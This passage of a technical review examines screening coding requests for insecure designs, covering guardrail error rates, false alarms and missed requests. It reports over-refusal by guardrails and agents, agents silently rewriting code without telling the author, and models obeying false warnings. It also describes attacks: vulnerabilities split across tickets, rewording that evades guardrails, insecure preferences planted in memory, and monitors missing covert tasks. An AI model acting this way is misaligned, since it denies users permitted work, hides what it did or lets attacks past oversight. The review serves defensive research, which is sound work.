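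Developers still test newer guardrail models on general harmful content. *Exstill* (2026) compares two new models with Qwen3Guard, LlamaGuard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the harmless content. LlamaGuard 4 flagged only 6.8%, but it was worse at detecting harm. As the malware results showed, a model can score well on general harm and still be almost unable to recognise insecure requests.

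*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* has the closest 2026 result on reading requests. It measures how often six open models, used as BRACE's weakness predictor, named the right weakness from the text of 119 CWEval tasks.

| Model | Right on first guess (%) | Right within three guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.8 | 48.7 |
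| Qwen3-8B | 12.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0 | 27.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.6 | 21.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.0 | 9.2 |

A guess counted only if its CWE number matched exactly. Of the 50 tasks that Gemma-4-31B missed, 13 had a guess one step away in the catalogue, such as SQL injection instead of the broader category that contains it. Counting those as correct raises its result to 68.9%. Some other near misses would be less useful in practice. For example, one confused a flaw that lets an attacker choose where a server sends requests with one that redirects a user's browser. Both involve untrusted web addresses, but fixing the redirect flaw would not be enough to stop the server requests.

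The two newest models were the most accurate, which suggests that models are getting better at recognising insecure requests. But every task in the test had a known weakness, so the results don't show whether a model would wrongly flag an acceptable ticket.

The same study tested how well general models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, judge finished code. GPT-5.5 flagged 91% of 400 vulnerable programs but also wrongly flagged 76% of 400 secure ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 88% and 62%. These models missed far less vulnerable code than the guardrail models did. They might behave quite differently on requests, which contain less to find fault with, so these figures don't show how well they would screen requests.

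In *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no reliable way to detect requests that lead a model to write insecure code. They found few suitable benchmarks, so they built two of 200 prompts each, one on logins and permissions and the other on cloud systems and network protocols.

Their own detector, CodeSIFT, judges a whole batch of requests at once. A coding model first answers every request. CodeSIFT then estimates how far the model's internal parameters would shift if training gave slightly more weight to each answer:

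```
score = size of (H⁻¹ × g)
```

Here g describes how changing each parameter would affect the model's fit to the answer, and H describes how sharply its fit to ordinary training data responds to parameter changes. An answer unlike the code the model normally learns from should need a larger shift. Finally, a statistical test compares the batch's scores with those of known harmless requests.

CodeSIFT reached an AUC of 0.98 with three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters when a moderate or large share of the requests in a batch were harmful. That figure measures how well it separates batches, so it isn't comparable with the figures for single requests. CodeSIFT also needs access to the coding model's parameters and an answer to every request, so it can't screen requests before the code is written. A team could use it to learn that this week's tickets include something unusual, but would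 still have to find which ones to change.

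## How many false alarms would a screen raise?

In the invented example that explained precision earlier, false alarms outnumbered correct flags by more than two to one. A realistic estimate requires measured error rates and a base rate. Kang and colleagues measured the error rates of guardrail models, but only on specially written requests. Nobody appears to have measured the base rate, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

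### From error rates to precision

Call the recall R, the false-alarm rate F and the base rate p. Correct flags then make up a share pR of all requests, and false alarms a share (1 − p)F, so

```
precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)
```

Suppose 50 of 1,000 screened requests are insecure. Granite Guardian 3B had a recall of 0.433 and a false-alarm rate of 0.065, so it would correctly flag about 22 of the 50 insecure requests and wrongly flag about 62 of the 950 acceptable ones, for a precision of 26%. LLM Guard, with a recall of 0.308 and a false-alarm rate of 0.008, would flag about 15 requests correctly and 8 wrongly. Its precision would be 67%, but it would miss about 35 of the insecure requests.

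The table repeats the calculation with 10 insecure requests in 1,000. Both base rates are assumptions.

| Model | Assumed base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Insecure requests missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 5% | 22 | 62 | 28 | 26% |
| LLM Guard | 5% | 15 | 8 | 35 | 67% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 1% | 4 | 64 | 6 | 6% |
| LLM Guard | 1% | 3 | 8 | 7 | 28% |

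A screen raises almost as many false alarms at a 5% base rate as at 1%, because nearly all requests are acceptable at both rates, but at 1% there are only a fifth as many insecure requests to find. For more than half of the flags to be correct, R/F has to exceed the number of acceptable requests per insecure one, which is 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. R/F is about 7 for Granite Guardian 3B and 39 for LLM Guard.

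LLM Guard's precision is also very uncertain, because its false-alarm rate was estimated from three false alarms among 367 acceptable requests. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.3% to 2.4%, so at a 5% base rate, precision could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The acceptable requests in that test were also close copies of the insecure ones. A ticket to change the colour of a button should be much easier to recognise as acceptable, so the false-alarm rate in daily use could well be lower.

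A general model prompted to review requests might do far worse. If it made errors on requests as often as GPT-5.5 did on finished code, it would flag about 770 of the 1,000 requests at a 5% base rate, and only 6% of those flags would be correct.

### What is the real base rate?

*WildCode Revisited* analyses code that ChatGPT wrote in real conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. OpenGrep, a static analyser, flagged code in 1,562 of those conversations. The paper gives the total number of conversations as 48,391 where it reports this result and 82,843 elsewhere, so the share is either 3.2% or 1.9%.

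The analyser examined only the code, so neither figure is a base rate for requests. About three quarters of the conversations used versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old. The analyser also misses many flaws, so the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds. Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. For SQL injection, the paper reports 61 flagged conversations out of 970, which is 6.3%, but gives the rate as 3.93%.

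People in the study rarely asked for deliberately vulnerable code. The study found 3,032 conversations with code that generates random numbers, but confirmed only 17 cases where the code used a predictable generator for something that needed to be secret, such as a password. A screen that flagged every request involving random numbers would therefore be wrong more than 99% of the time.

Newer data come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 229,000 prompts from almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents. The prompts came from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, so the sample may not be typical. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose. Only 12.1% were requests for new code, while 18.2% were requests to explain existing code and 12.6% concerned Git, which tracks versions of a project.

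Baumann and colleagues did not label any prompts as insecure, but their figures show how much the base rate depends on which prompts the screen reads. If 5% of the prompts asking for new code were insecure and all other prompts were acceptable, the base rate across all prompts would be only 0.6%, and precision would fall to about 4% for Granite Guardian 3B and 19% for LLM Guard. These estimates are too pessimistic, since a request to fix or reorganise code can also be insecure. Still, a screen would be more precise if it skipped prompts that don't ask for any change to the code.

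A session in the same data contains about 13 prompts on average. As a rough estimate, if the guardrail models' false-alarm rates held for these prompts, Granite Guardian 3B would interrupt a developer with a false alarm nearly once per session, and LLM Guard about once every ten sessions.

A team could estimate its own base rate by having someone label a random sample of past tickets, but a precise estimate would require a large sample. If 5 tickets out of 500 turned out to be insecure, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate would still run from 0.4% to 2.3%. With LLM Guard's error rates, precision could then be anywhere from 14% to 48%.

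### Where false alarms come from

A flag is a false alarm if nobody needs to change the request. Some false alarms come from requests that describe a real weakness, but one that is harmless or unavoidable where the code will run. The examples below are invented.

| Source of the false alarm | Acceptable request | What the screen would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching or security testing | "Write a login page with an SQL injection flaw for our security course." | The page will run only on an isolated training machine |
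| An old system that needs a weak algorithm | "Connect to the warehouse printer, which supports only TLS 1.0." (TLS 1.0 is an outdated encryption protocol.) | Nobody can upgrade the printer, and the company has accepted the risk |
| Input that no outsider controls | "Build each report's SQL from the table names in our settings file." | Only administrators can edit the file |
| A safeguard elsewhere in the codebase | "Print the customer's name at the top of the page." | The web framework already makes stored text harmless |
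| A vulnerability mentioned in order to avoid it | "Make sure nobody can use SQL injection on the search box." | The ticket asks for a protection |

A careful reader can recognise the last kind from the ticket alone, but a keyword screen cannot. *WildCode Revisited* found only two English conversations that mentioned ReDoS, an attack that stalls a program with input its text-matching rules take extremely long to process, and neither user was asking for insecure code. In one, the user pasted in a security report about a software package and asked how to respond. In the other, ReDoS was one item in a list of 100 types of vulnerability.

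The other four kinds depend on facts that tickets often leave out. Static analysers have a similar problem even though they can read the code. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL on Java projects with known vulnerabilities and reviewed 50 false alarms from each of the ten rules that raised the most.

In 36.6% of the 500 cases, CodeQL had missed a check or some other condition that made the code safe. Another 29.4% were in code that attackers could not reach in normal use, such as tests and offline tools. A further 27.6% came from a mistake about who could control a value or see the output. In one project, for example, CodeQL correctly detected that a web request could influence a file name, but only administrators could send that request. For the rule about building SQL from pieces of text, half of the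 false alarms were in tests, examples and other code outside the live product. These percentages weight each rule equally, so they don't show the mix a developer would see. A screen usually has less information about the project than CodeQL, so it would probably make these mistakes more often.

One remedy is to write exceptions for recurring false alarms. The exceptions the researchers added to CodeQL's rules removed 81.8% of the false alarms they had reviewed but only 15.8% of the results in the full dataset, because many applied to just one project. The exceptions also removed 7 of the 56 correct results. A screen's exceptions could become wrong later if the facts behind them change. For example, a settings file that only administrators can edit today may become editable through a public web form next year.

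Another remedy is to check each flag a second time. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents review a static analyser's findings. On a standard set of test programs, the system cut false alarms from 560 to 64 and raised precision from 69.5% to 95.1%, which implies that it lost only about 3% of the correct findings. If a second check worked equally well on Granite Guardian 3B's flags at a 5% base rate, it would leave about 21 correct flags and 7 false alarms. This estimate is optimistic because the agents could look for the missing safeguard in the code, while a reviewer of tickets often has nothing comparable to check.

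### When the coding model receives a false alarm

A developer who gets a false alarm can dismiss it after a few minutes, but a coding model that receives the warning directly may try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied false alarms about code. It took 15 tasks on which two models had always written secure programs, and altered the security rules to flag harmless code. Some altered rules flagged something every correct solution needs, such as a call to the hashing library in a hashing task. Others flagged something the model could replace, such as one of two equivalent ways of reserving memory.

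In the usual arrangement, called post-hoc repair in the paper, a scanner checks the finished program and the model rewrites it if the scanner raises a warning. The paper's own system, SecReason, interrupts the model while it is still reasoning and drafting code. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the final program did not work.

| Warning | Post-hoc repair, Qwen3.6-35B | Post-hoc repair, Gemma-4-26B | SecReason, Qwen3.6-35B | SecReason, Gemma-4-26B |
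|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarm | 5.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| About replaceable code | 10.7 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| About essential code | 14.7 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

With post-hoc repair, false alarms raised the failure rate by 5.3 to 10.7 percentage points and multiplied token use by 2.8 to 4.4. Each figure comes from a small sample of 75 runs, so a rise of 10.7 points means eight more failures.

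In 75% of the post-hoc cases that Han and colleagues examined, the model accepted the false alarm and tried to remove the harmless code. When the warning arrived during reasoning, the model explicitly rejected it in 45% of the runs they examined. The researchers suggest that a model that is still reasoning can compare the warning with its plan. All these warnings concerned code that the model had already written. A false alarm about a request would arrive before the model had a program to break or a plan to compare the warning with, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

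Lunghi and colleagues tested something closer to a warning about a request. Whenever Semgrep flagged a line, their system deleted that line and everything after it, added advice to the user's message, and had the model continue. They instructed the model to ignore the advice if it conflicted with the task. BaxBench requires programs to allow outside connections, and Semgrep wrongly flags the setting that does this. In 79 of 83 cases where the original program had worked, the models removed the setting despite this instruction.

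The result can look like better security, because an attack can't succeed against an application that nobody can reach. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that the benchmark's attacks could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that both worked and were secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

Models don't always obey, however. When a different rule flagged opening web addresses computed at run time, which many of the tasks called for, the same model kept the behaviour in 53.4% of cases. But relying on this would be unwise. In the earlier example of a ticket that lets users choose which column to sort by, a mistaken instruction from the screen never to assemble SQL from text might lead the coding model to leave out the sorting.

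### Alarm fatigue and the choice of a cut-off

The best cut-off for a screen's score depends on what its two kinds of mistake cost. Let q be the probability that a request with a given score is insecure, m the average cost of missing an insecure request, and c the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring the time spent on correct flags, raising a flag is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent, qm, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − q)c. This gives

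```
flag if q > c / (c + m)
```

If a false alarm wastes 10 minutes and a miss wastes 5 hours on average (both figures are invented), the screen should flag any request with more than about a 3% chance of being insecure. The average for a miss should include cases where the coding model ignores the bad advice or a later check finds the flaw, so a team with good code review can use a higher cut-off. A false alarm also wastes less time if the screen only warns the request's author instead of blocking the request.

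The same reasoning applies to choosing between two detectors that only answer yes or no. At a 5% base rate, Granite Guardian 3B would catch about 6 more insecure requests per 1,000 than LLM Guard and raise about 54 more false alarms. Granite Guardian is therefore the better choice only if a miss is at least 9 times as bad as a false alarm. At a 1% base rate, a miss would have to be at least 45 times as bad.

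These calculations assume that people check the hundredth flag as carefully as the first, which is unlikely. With the invented costs above and a 5% base rate, flagging every request would cost less than having no screen, but developers would soon stop reading the flags. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) reviews research on security scanners for code. More than two thirds of the papers it covers report false alarms as a recurring problem, nearly twice as many as report the next most common complaint, poor output. Hours wasted on false alarms can also make developers trust the tool less.

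Developers can tell a code scanner to ignore a particular finding from then on. This would help much less with a screen, because most tickets are new.

Developers who tire of false alarms may ignore correct flags too, which can cancel out the benefit of higher recall. LLM Guard has lower recall than Granite Guardian 3B, but at either base rate it would prevent more insecure requests if developers acted on all of its correct flags and on fewer than 71% of Granite Guardian 3B's. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes a survey at Microsoft in which developers were willing to accept some missed problems in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

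In their study of CodeQL, Sajadi and colleagues write that most developers expect a false-positive rate below 15–20% before they will adopt a tool. They seem to mean the share of warnings that are wrong, which corresponds to a precision of at least 80%. At a 1% base rate, a screen with LLM Guard's recall would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1 in 1,300 acceptable requests to reach 80% precision. That is about a tenth of LLM Guard's measured rate. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing nearly 4,000 acceptable requests without a single false alarm.

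## Which insecure requests does a screen miss?

Some insecure requests would get past a screen at any practical cut-off, because the text it checks gives little or no sign of the flaw. The request may describe an ordinary feature, or it may be unsafe only in combination with other requests. The insecure instruction may be in text the screen doesn't check, or someone may have worded the request to avoid detection. Most of the evidence comes from tests of coding models and of monitors for malicious use, which show where a screen is likely to fail but not how often.

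### Ordinary feature requests

Suppose the customer search already uses a parameterised query when this ticket arrives:

> Staff often remember only part of a name. Typing "Oka" should find Okafor.

A secure program keeps the placeholder and changes only the comparison:

```
sql = "SELECT name, phone FROM customers
       WHERE region = 'north' AND name LIKE ?"
run(sql, typed + "%")
```

In SQL, LIKE compares text with a pattern, and the percent sign stands for any characters that follow. A less careful program would paste the typed text into the query. The ticket itself is fine, since it asks for a useful feature that can be built securely.

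*Usability as a Weapon* studied how requirements like this one affect security. The study gave 75 tasks, three for each of 25 weakness types, to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Depending on the model, 37 to 55 of the first answers both worked and were secure. A language model then added a usability requirement to each task that had a working, secure answer, and the researchers checked whether the new program still worked but had lost its protection against the weakness.

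| Added requirement | Example | Became vulnerable, range across models (%) | Became vulnerable at the first attempt, all models together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new feature | Matching part of a name | 82–86 | 51 |
| A limit on how to write or run the program | Simpler code | 56–61 | about 38 |
| Usability ahead of security | Letting some users write their own query syntax | 92–98 | 83 |

The researchers deliberately looked for requirements that favour an insecure method, so even the first-attempt figures don't show how often failures occur in everyday use. The ranges also count a task as vulnerable if any of up to three attempts succeeded. The researchers counted only tasks that began with a secure program, so any change could only be for the worse. Sternfeld and colleagues found that even a typing error can turn secure code into vulnerable code, so other edits to these tasks might have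 caused some of the same failures.

Flagging a request with either of the first two kinds of requirement would be a false alarm. The researchers required every added feature to have a secure solution and did not let any limit on the program prescribe an insecure method. They checked 30 requests of each kind by hand, and all but one met these conditions. The exception allowed only one encryption algorithm but also required an older format that the algorithm couldn't support.

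GPT-5.2 had also reviewed every requirement before the coding models received it. It rejected any that looked malicious and any new feature that contradicted the security goal, which is close to what a screen for required flaws would do. The requests that led to vulnerable code had therefore already passed a similar review, and in most cases passing them was correct.

Requests that put usability ahead of security can make a flaw part of the requirements, as when a ticket says that some users must be able to type their own query syntax into a search field. These requests led to vulnerable code most often, so a screen that caught them would be especially useful. The researchers did not run a screen on them, and GPT-5.2 had checked them only for malicious intent.

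More information about the project would help little with the first two kinds, because the secure and the insecure program both fit the request. A more secure coding model may not be enough either. Gemini 3 Flash gave the most secure first answers, yet 82% of them became vulnerable after the researchers added a feature. The models also fail on different requests. When limits on the program made DeepSeek-V3.2 write vulnerable code, the same limits had that effect on the other models only 5% to 16% of the time. A screen trained on one model's failures would therefore often be wrong about another's.

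The type of weakness also matters. Adding a feature removed the protection in none of the 11 cases in the category that contains SQL injection, but in all four cases of XPath injection. Current models would therefore probably handle the partial-name ticket safely, but might fail on a similar ticket for an XML file.

A screen could add a specific constraint to the ticket, such as "use a query parameter for partial matches too", and pass it on instead of flagging it. A general reminder does less. When Gemini 3 Flash was told to make sure the code was secure, the share of tasks that became vulnerable fell from 82% to 76% for new features (three tasks out of 55) and from 56% to 44% for limits on the program (seven out of 55). For requests that put usability first, the share rose from 94% to 96%.

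Checking the finished code can show whether the placeholder is still there, so it is better suited to catching these flaws, but it needs the right tests. The benchmark's own tests missed 56% of the programs that became vulnerable because of a limit on how to write or run them. The researchers found the missed flaws only with extra tests, which a language model wrote after comparing the old program with the new one.

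### Flaws spread over several requests

Two tickets that are each secure on their own can together produce a vulnerable program. Suppose one ticket asks for code that builds each report's SQL from a settings file that only administrators can edit, and a later ticket lets branch managers change the same settings on a web page. Branch managers can then insert their own text into the SQL. A screen that reads only the second ticket is likely to miss this because nothing in that ticket shows that the settings are used in SQL.

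An attacker with access to a team's tickets could deliberately split a vulnerability across several that each look ordinary. Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in *MOSAIC-Bench* that nine coding agents produced exploitable code 53% to 86% of the time when a vulnerability was split this way across three tickets. Letting the agents remember the earlier tickets only partly solved the problem.

Spreading a task over several messages may also lead to insecure code when nobody intends it. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) reports a small test on 50 tasks in which 54% of o4-mini's programs were both correct and secure when the whole task came in one message, compared with 48% over three messages and 38% over ten. Some of this decline may come from programs that no longer worked rather than from programs that became insecure.

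One possible defence is a monitor that reads all the requests so far each time a new one arrives and judges whether together they serve a harmful purpose. Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) developed such monitors for harmful tasks that a user has split into innocent-looking steps. According to Steinberg and Gal, the monitors detected about 93% of these attacks. Detection got worse when unrelated harmless requests came between the steps, as they do in most real lists of tickets.

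Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, used the same collection to test when a monitor raises the alarm. The collection contains 582 harmful sequences, each three to thirteen requests long, and 583 harmless ones. A language model acted as the agent carrying out the requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless sequences well, with an AUC of 0.95.

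Timing the alarms was much harder. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and no later than the step that achieved the harmful goal. All 17 monitor set-ups did poorly on this measure for split tasks. The AUC of 0.95 also doesn't carry over to a screen, because those monitors had access to the agent's actions and a screen has only the requests. A screen has even less room for error over timing. It flags harmless work if it reacts to the first ticket, but the vulnerable code already exists if it waits until after the last one.

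Giving a monitor more history does not necessarily help. Pramod and colleagues cite a study in which an agent spread a covert task over several code changes. Monitors given more of the history still missed it, and only one that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

Such a record can also cover many conversations without much delay. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for cyberattacks that an attacker has split across several user accounts. It scores each request separately and groups it with similar ones. When enough suspicious signs build up in a group, a language model reads the related requests together. The monitor caught these attacks about 30% earlier than one that read each conversation separately, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless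 traffic grew.

A screen could group tickets in a similar way, by the data and settings they affect. When the ticket about branch managers arrived, the screen would look up the older ticket about report queries and give both to a reviewer. Nobody appears to have tested this for insecure designs. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that much safety testing still uses single messages, so most published results for guardrail models are little help in judging whether the models catch flaws of this kind.

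The monitors described here look for signs of a hidden harmful aim, which two honest people writing tickets a year apart don't have. To catch their mistake, the screen would have to record the fact that made the first ticket safe, "only administrators can edit this file", and detect when a later ticket changes it. A better language model might connect the two if it had both tickets, but it could not do so from the second ticket alone. A check on the finished code may catch the mistake more easily, because the web page, the settings file and the query are all in the codebase by then.

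### Insecure preferences stored elsewhere

An assistant can also follow an insecure instruction that isn't in any ticket. While debugging, a developer might tell the assistant to skip certificate validation from now on. The assistant saves this as a preference and applies it weeks later to a ticket that only asks for a payment page. Screening that ticket doesn't catch the instruction.

*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* measured this effect in ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok, using 100 tasks in Python and 94 in four other languages. For each task, the assistant's memory held a preference for the insecure method that would cause the weakness being tested, with easier debugging as the stated reason. The average vulnerability rate rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the language. Every preference matched its task, so these figures show the effect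 of relevant preferences, and most stored preferences would not be relevant.

The researchers also put the same preferences directly into the request. This table gives the results for the Python tasks, in percent.

| Assistant and location of the preference | Vulnerable programs | Vulnerable programs that came with a security warning | Answers that mentioned the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no preference | 53.0 | 22.0 | 0 |
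| ChatGPT, in memory | 64.0 | 27.6 | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT, in the request | 61.3 | 67.4 | 56.3 |
| Gemini, no preference | 55.0 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Gemini, in memory | 70.3 | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| Gemini, in the request | 62.0 | 57.5 | 57.3 |

A preference stored in memory did at least as much damage as one in the request, but it was far harder to notice. Most of the vulnerable programs came with a warning when the preference was in the request, but few did when it was in memory, and the assistants rarely mentioned that a stored preference had affected the code. The versions tested, GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, and newer ones may give more warnings.

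Stored preferences don't seem to weaken either. ChatGPT's vulnerability rate stayed as high when the researchers added up to 14 harmless preferences alongside the insecure one. Storing a different insecure preference did not replace the first. When a new preference directly contradicted the old one, ChatGPT replaced the old one and Gemini kept both.

More context would help the screen a great deal. It should read everything the coding model receives, including stored preferences, the assistant's general instructions and project files such as CLAUDE.md. A team that builds its own assistant can arrange this, but a team using a commercial service may be unable to see which preferences the assistant retrieved for a given request. The researchers recommend that assistants show users these preferences.

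Checking each preference before it is stored could help even more. The filter that does this caught all 29 risky preferences in the test with GPT-4o and all 28 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, taking 1.5 and 2.9 seconds per preference, respectively. The samples are small, and even 29 out of 29 is compatible with a true recall of about 88%. The preferences were also easy to judge because they named the insecure method, such as an outdated hash function. A preference like "Keep things simple" could also favour insecure code but would be much harder to judge.

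The test included no acceptable preferences, so it doesn't measure how often the filter would flag one by mistake. Such false alarms would probably matter less than false alarms about tickets, because people save preferences far less often than they write requests. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes a similar check on changes to the information an assistant stores. The check costs less than $0.004 per run on average. It asks the user to confirm a suspicious change, so a false alarm takes only a moment to resolve.

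If an insecure preference is in memory, a security reminder in the request can reduce its effect. On the tasks where the stored preference had caused the flaw, a one-sentence reminder lowered the average vulnerability rate from 53% to 29% for ChatGPT and from 54% to 20% for Gemini. The reminder also lowered the share of working programs by about 16 percentage points for ChatGPT and 6 for Gemini.

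### Deliberate rewording

Some people will try to get an insecure request past the screen. This is probably rare within a company, since most people writing requests there want their software to be secure. It matters more when outsiders can write the requests, as in open-source projects where anyone can suggest a feature and a maintainer may hand the suggestion to a coding agent.

Kang and colleagues tested five of the strongest guardrail models in their benchmark by taking unsafe requests that all five had flagged and adding text meant to mislead the models. The miss rate for insecure code rose to 62% for WildGuard, 69% for Aegis Defensive, 85% for LLM Guard, 92% for MDJudge 2 and 100% for Granite Guardian 5B. These models had already missed most insecure requests in their original wording, so very little protection remained.

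The sample was small, however. All five percentages are consistent with a sample of 13 requests, and it can't have included more than about 42, because WildGuard had flagged only about that many insecure requests. If it had 13, the 95% confidence interval for WildGuard's 62% runs from 36% to 82%, so the ranking of the models means little.

WildGuard did far better on biased code, missing only 7% of the altered requests. A model that detects a type of harm well may also be more likely to detect it when the request is reworded. If so, training a guardrail model on insecure designs could help it catch both ordinary and reworded requests. But the pattern doesn't hold for every model, since LLM Guard missed 99% of the altered requests for biased code.

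Rewording can also weaken defences that work inside or around the coding model. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) audited three of them in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* SVEN and SafeCoder train a model to write secure code, while PromSec keeps revising the prompt until a scanner stops finding flaws. The researchers changed each task's comments, for example by making them more informal or reversing their security advice. On the methods' original security tests, the share of programs judged secure fell by up to 13 percentage points for SVEN and 8 for SafeCoder, but rose for PromSec.

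Tessa and colleagues then counted only programs that were both secure and working. They describe the share of such programs as collapsing to between 3% and 17% after the changes, but it was already very low before them.

| Method | Original comments (%) | Reversed advice (%) | Informal style (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 7.0 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| SafeCoder | 10.2 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| PromSec | 15.5 | 17.6 | 15.2 |

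Reversing the security advice made little difference on this measure, and two of the three methods scored slightly higher. The informal style roughly halved the scores for SVEN and SafeCoder, partly because some programs were missing. SafeCoder returned code for only 46% of the informal tasks, down from 73%.

The figures are also doubtful. SafeCoder's score for secure, working programs is 10.2%, more than three times the share that passed the unit tests, even though a program had to pass those tests and every other check to count as secure and working. The methods also rely on very old models, such as CodeLlama 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The audit is therefore better evidence that these defences were already weak than that rewording defeats them.

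More context is unlikely to help when someone words a request to evade the screen. A better model might help, especially if it judges what the program would do rather than how the request is worded. The prompted reviewer described earlier starts by identifying what data enters the feature and where it ends up. An author can hide a request's purpose, but a request that requires a flaw must still describe the unsafe step in some form. A reviewer that first writes out the data's path, and then judges only that path, might therefore be harder to evade. This is untested, and misleading wording could also cause errors in the written path.

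Checking the finished code avoids part of the problem, because the wording of the request can't change what the code does. The check still needs to include tests that run the program. In the audit, CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs as secure even with the original comments, although 60% of them did not work. With the informal comments, it rated 99.6% as secure, although 76% did not work.

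## What should happen to a flagged request?

The assistant can refuse a flagged request, ask its author a question, add a security constraint and continue, propose a different design, or write the code as asked and send it to a stricter review. No published experiment appears to compare all five options, so the table below is based on reasoning about the three customer search tickets introduced at the start.

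| Response | "Exactly as typed" (required flaw) | WHERE clause as a string, for a demo (invited flaw) | Two-sentence ticket (unmentioned safeguards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Stops the flaw, but also the search | Unnecessary, since a secure program meets the request | Unnecessary, and would block nearly every ticket |
| Ask the author | Useful if the reason for the wording is unclear | Rarely needed | Best way to learn which customers staff may see |
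| Add a constraint | Contradicts the ticket | Best choice | Works for standard protections, such as making stored names harmless on the page |
| Propose a different design | Best choice | Rarely needed | Little to replace |
| Continue, with stricter review | Lets a known flaw into the code | Useful backup | Useful backup |

### Refusal

In *ASTRA*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present a system that automatically writes test requests to find weaknesses in coding assistants. They argue that refusal is the wrong response in secure code generation, because users expect the assistant to write secure code every time. If a guardrail refuses the customer search, the staff get no search at all, although a secure one takes barely more work.

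Their measurements support this. A guardrail refused 61% of the requests designed to produce vulnerable code, but also 46% of harmless coding requests. A model trained by deliberative alignment, which teaches it to reason through written safety rules before answering, refused 2% of the first group and 0% of the second. On test requests for new code, it produced vulnerable code 17% of the time, about the same as the guarded model's 15%. On requests to restructure existing code, it did so 16% of the time, compared with 44% for the guarded model.

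Refusing one request can also lead an assistant to refuse later, harmless ones. One assistant in the study rejected 51 of 122 harmless requests that came after a refusal.

No secure code can meet a request that requires a flaw, so the argument in *ASTRA* may work only where a secure solution exists. Even then, the AI has reason to refuse only the unsafe instruction, and it can still build the northern office's search.

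In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model to reject requests it cannot carry out safely and otherwise help with the safe part. During training, they found that a model rewarded only for avoiding vulnerable code learns to write no code at all. They therefore gave secure code a reward of 1, a refusal 0.8 and vulnerable code 0. Under this scheme, writing code has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the code has more than an 80% chance of being secure. A team that values a refusal less than this, as most developers with a deadline would, should accept a lower chance of secure code and check the result.

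A refusal does more harm when an agent is in the middle of a long job. In the tests of coding agents in *Permission Denied* (2026), several kinds of refusal ended the whole run. Frequent refusals are avoidable, though. *SkillShield* (2026) tested 36 combinations of model and added security rules on 731 harmless software tasks, and 32 of the combinations each refused at most 0.68% of the tasks. The worst combination refused 16.3%. Its rules came from past failures and used broad warning signs that also occur in ordinary work.

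### What coding agents do without a screen

Some coding agents already refuse insecure requests or quietly repair them. Steinberg and Gal's *MOSAIC-Bench*, which split vulnerabilities across three tickets, also tested four agents on single requests that described the whole change. The two Claude agents refused 78% to 89% of these requests. The two agents running in OpenAI's Codex mostly wrote a hardened version, which provides the feature without the vulnerability. Vulnerable output was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.3% for GPT-5.4 and 20.4% for GPT-5.3.

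These percentages are all consistent with a sample of 54 requests. If that was the sample size, Sonnet's true rate could be as high as about 7%, despite the observed 0%. It is also unclear how openly the requests asked for a vulnerability. Steinberg and Gal describe them as ordinary engineering tickets that don't name a weakness type, but they quote a refusal in which Opus wrote that the request "explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability". Opus also cited instructions not to introduce vulnerabilities, and an assistant without such instructions might behave differently. When the same changes were split across three tickets, nine agents refused only twice in all their runs, so a team can't rely on the coding model to object to a flaw that no single ticket reveals.

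Hardening gives the user a working feature, which is better than a refusal, but it causes problems if the agent doesn't mention it. If an agent silently replaces the joined query with a parameterised one, the search works, but the author doesn't learn that the request was insecure. The ticket still contains the words "exactly as typed", and a colleague may copy it for the southern office and give it to a model that follows it literally. The insecure wording may also express a real need. If managers were supposed to type their own search conditions, hardening would remove that feature, and nobody would know why it had stopped working.

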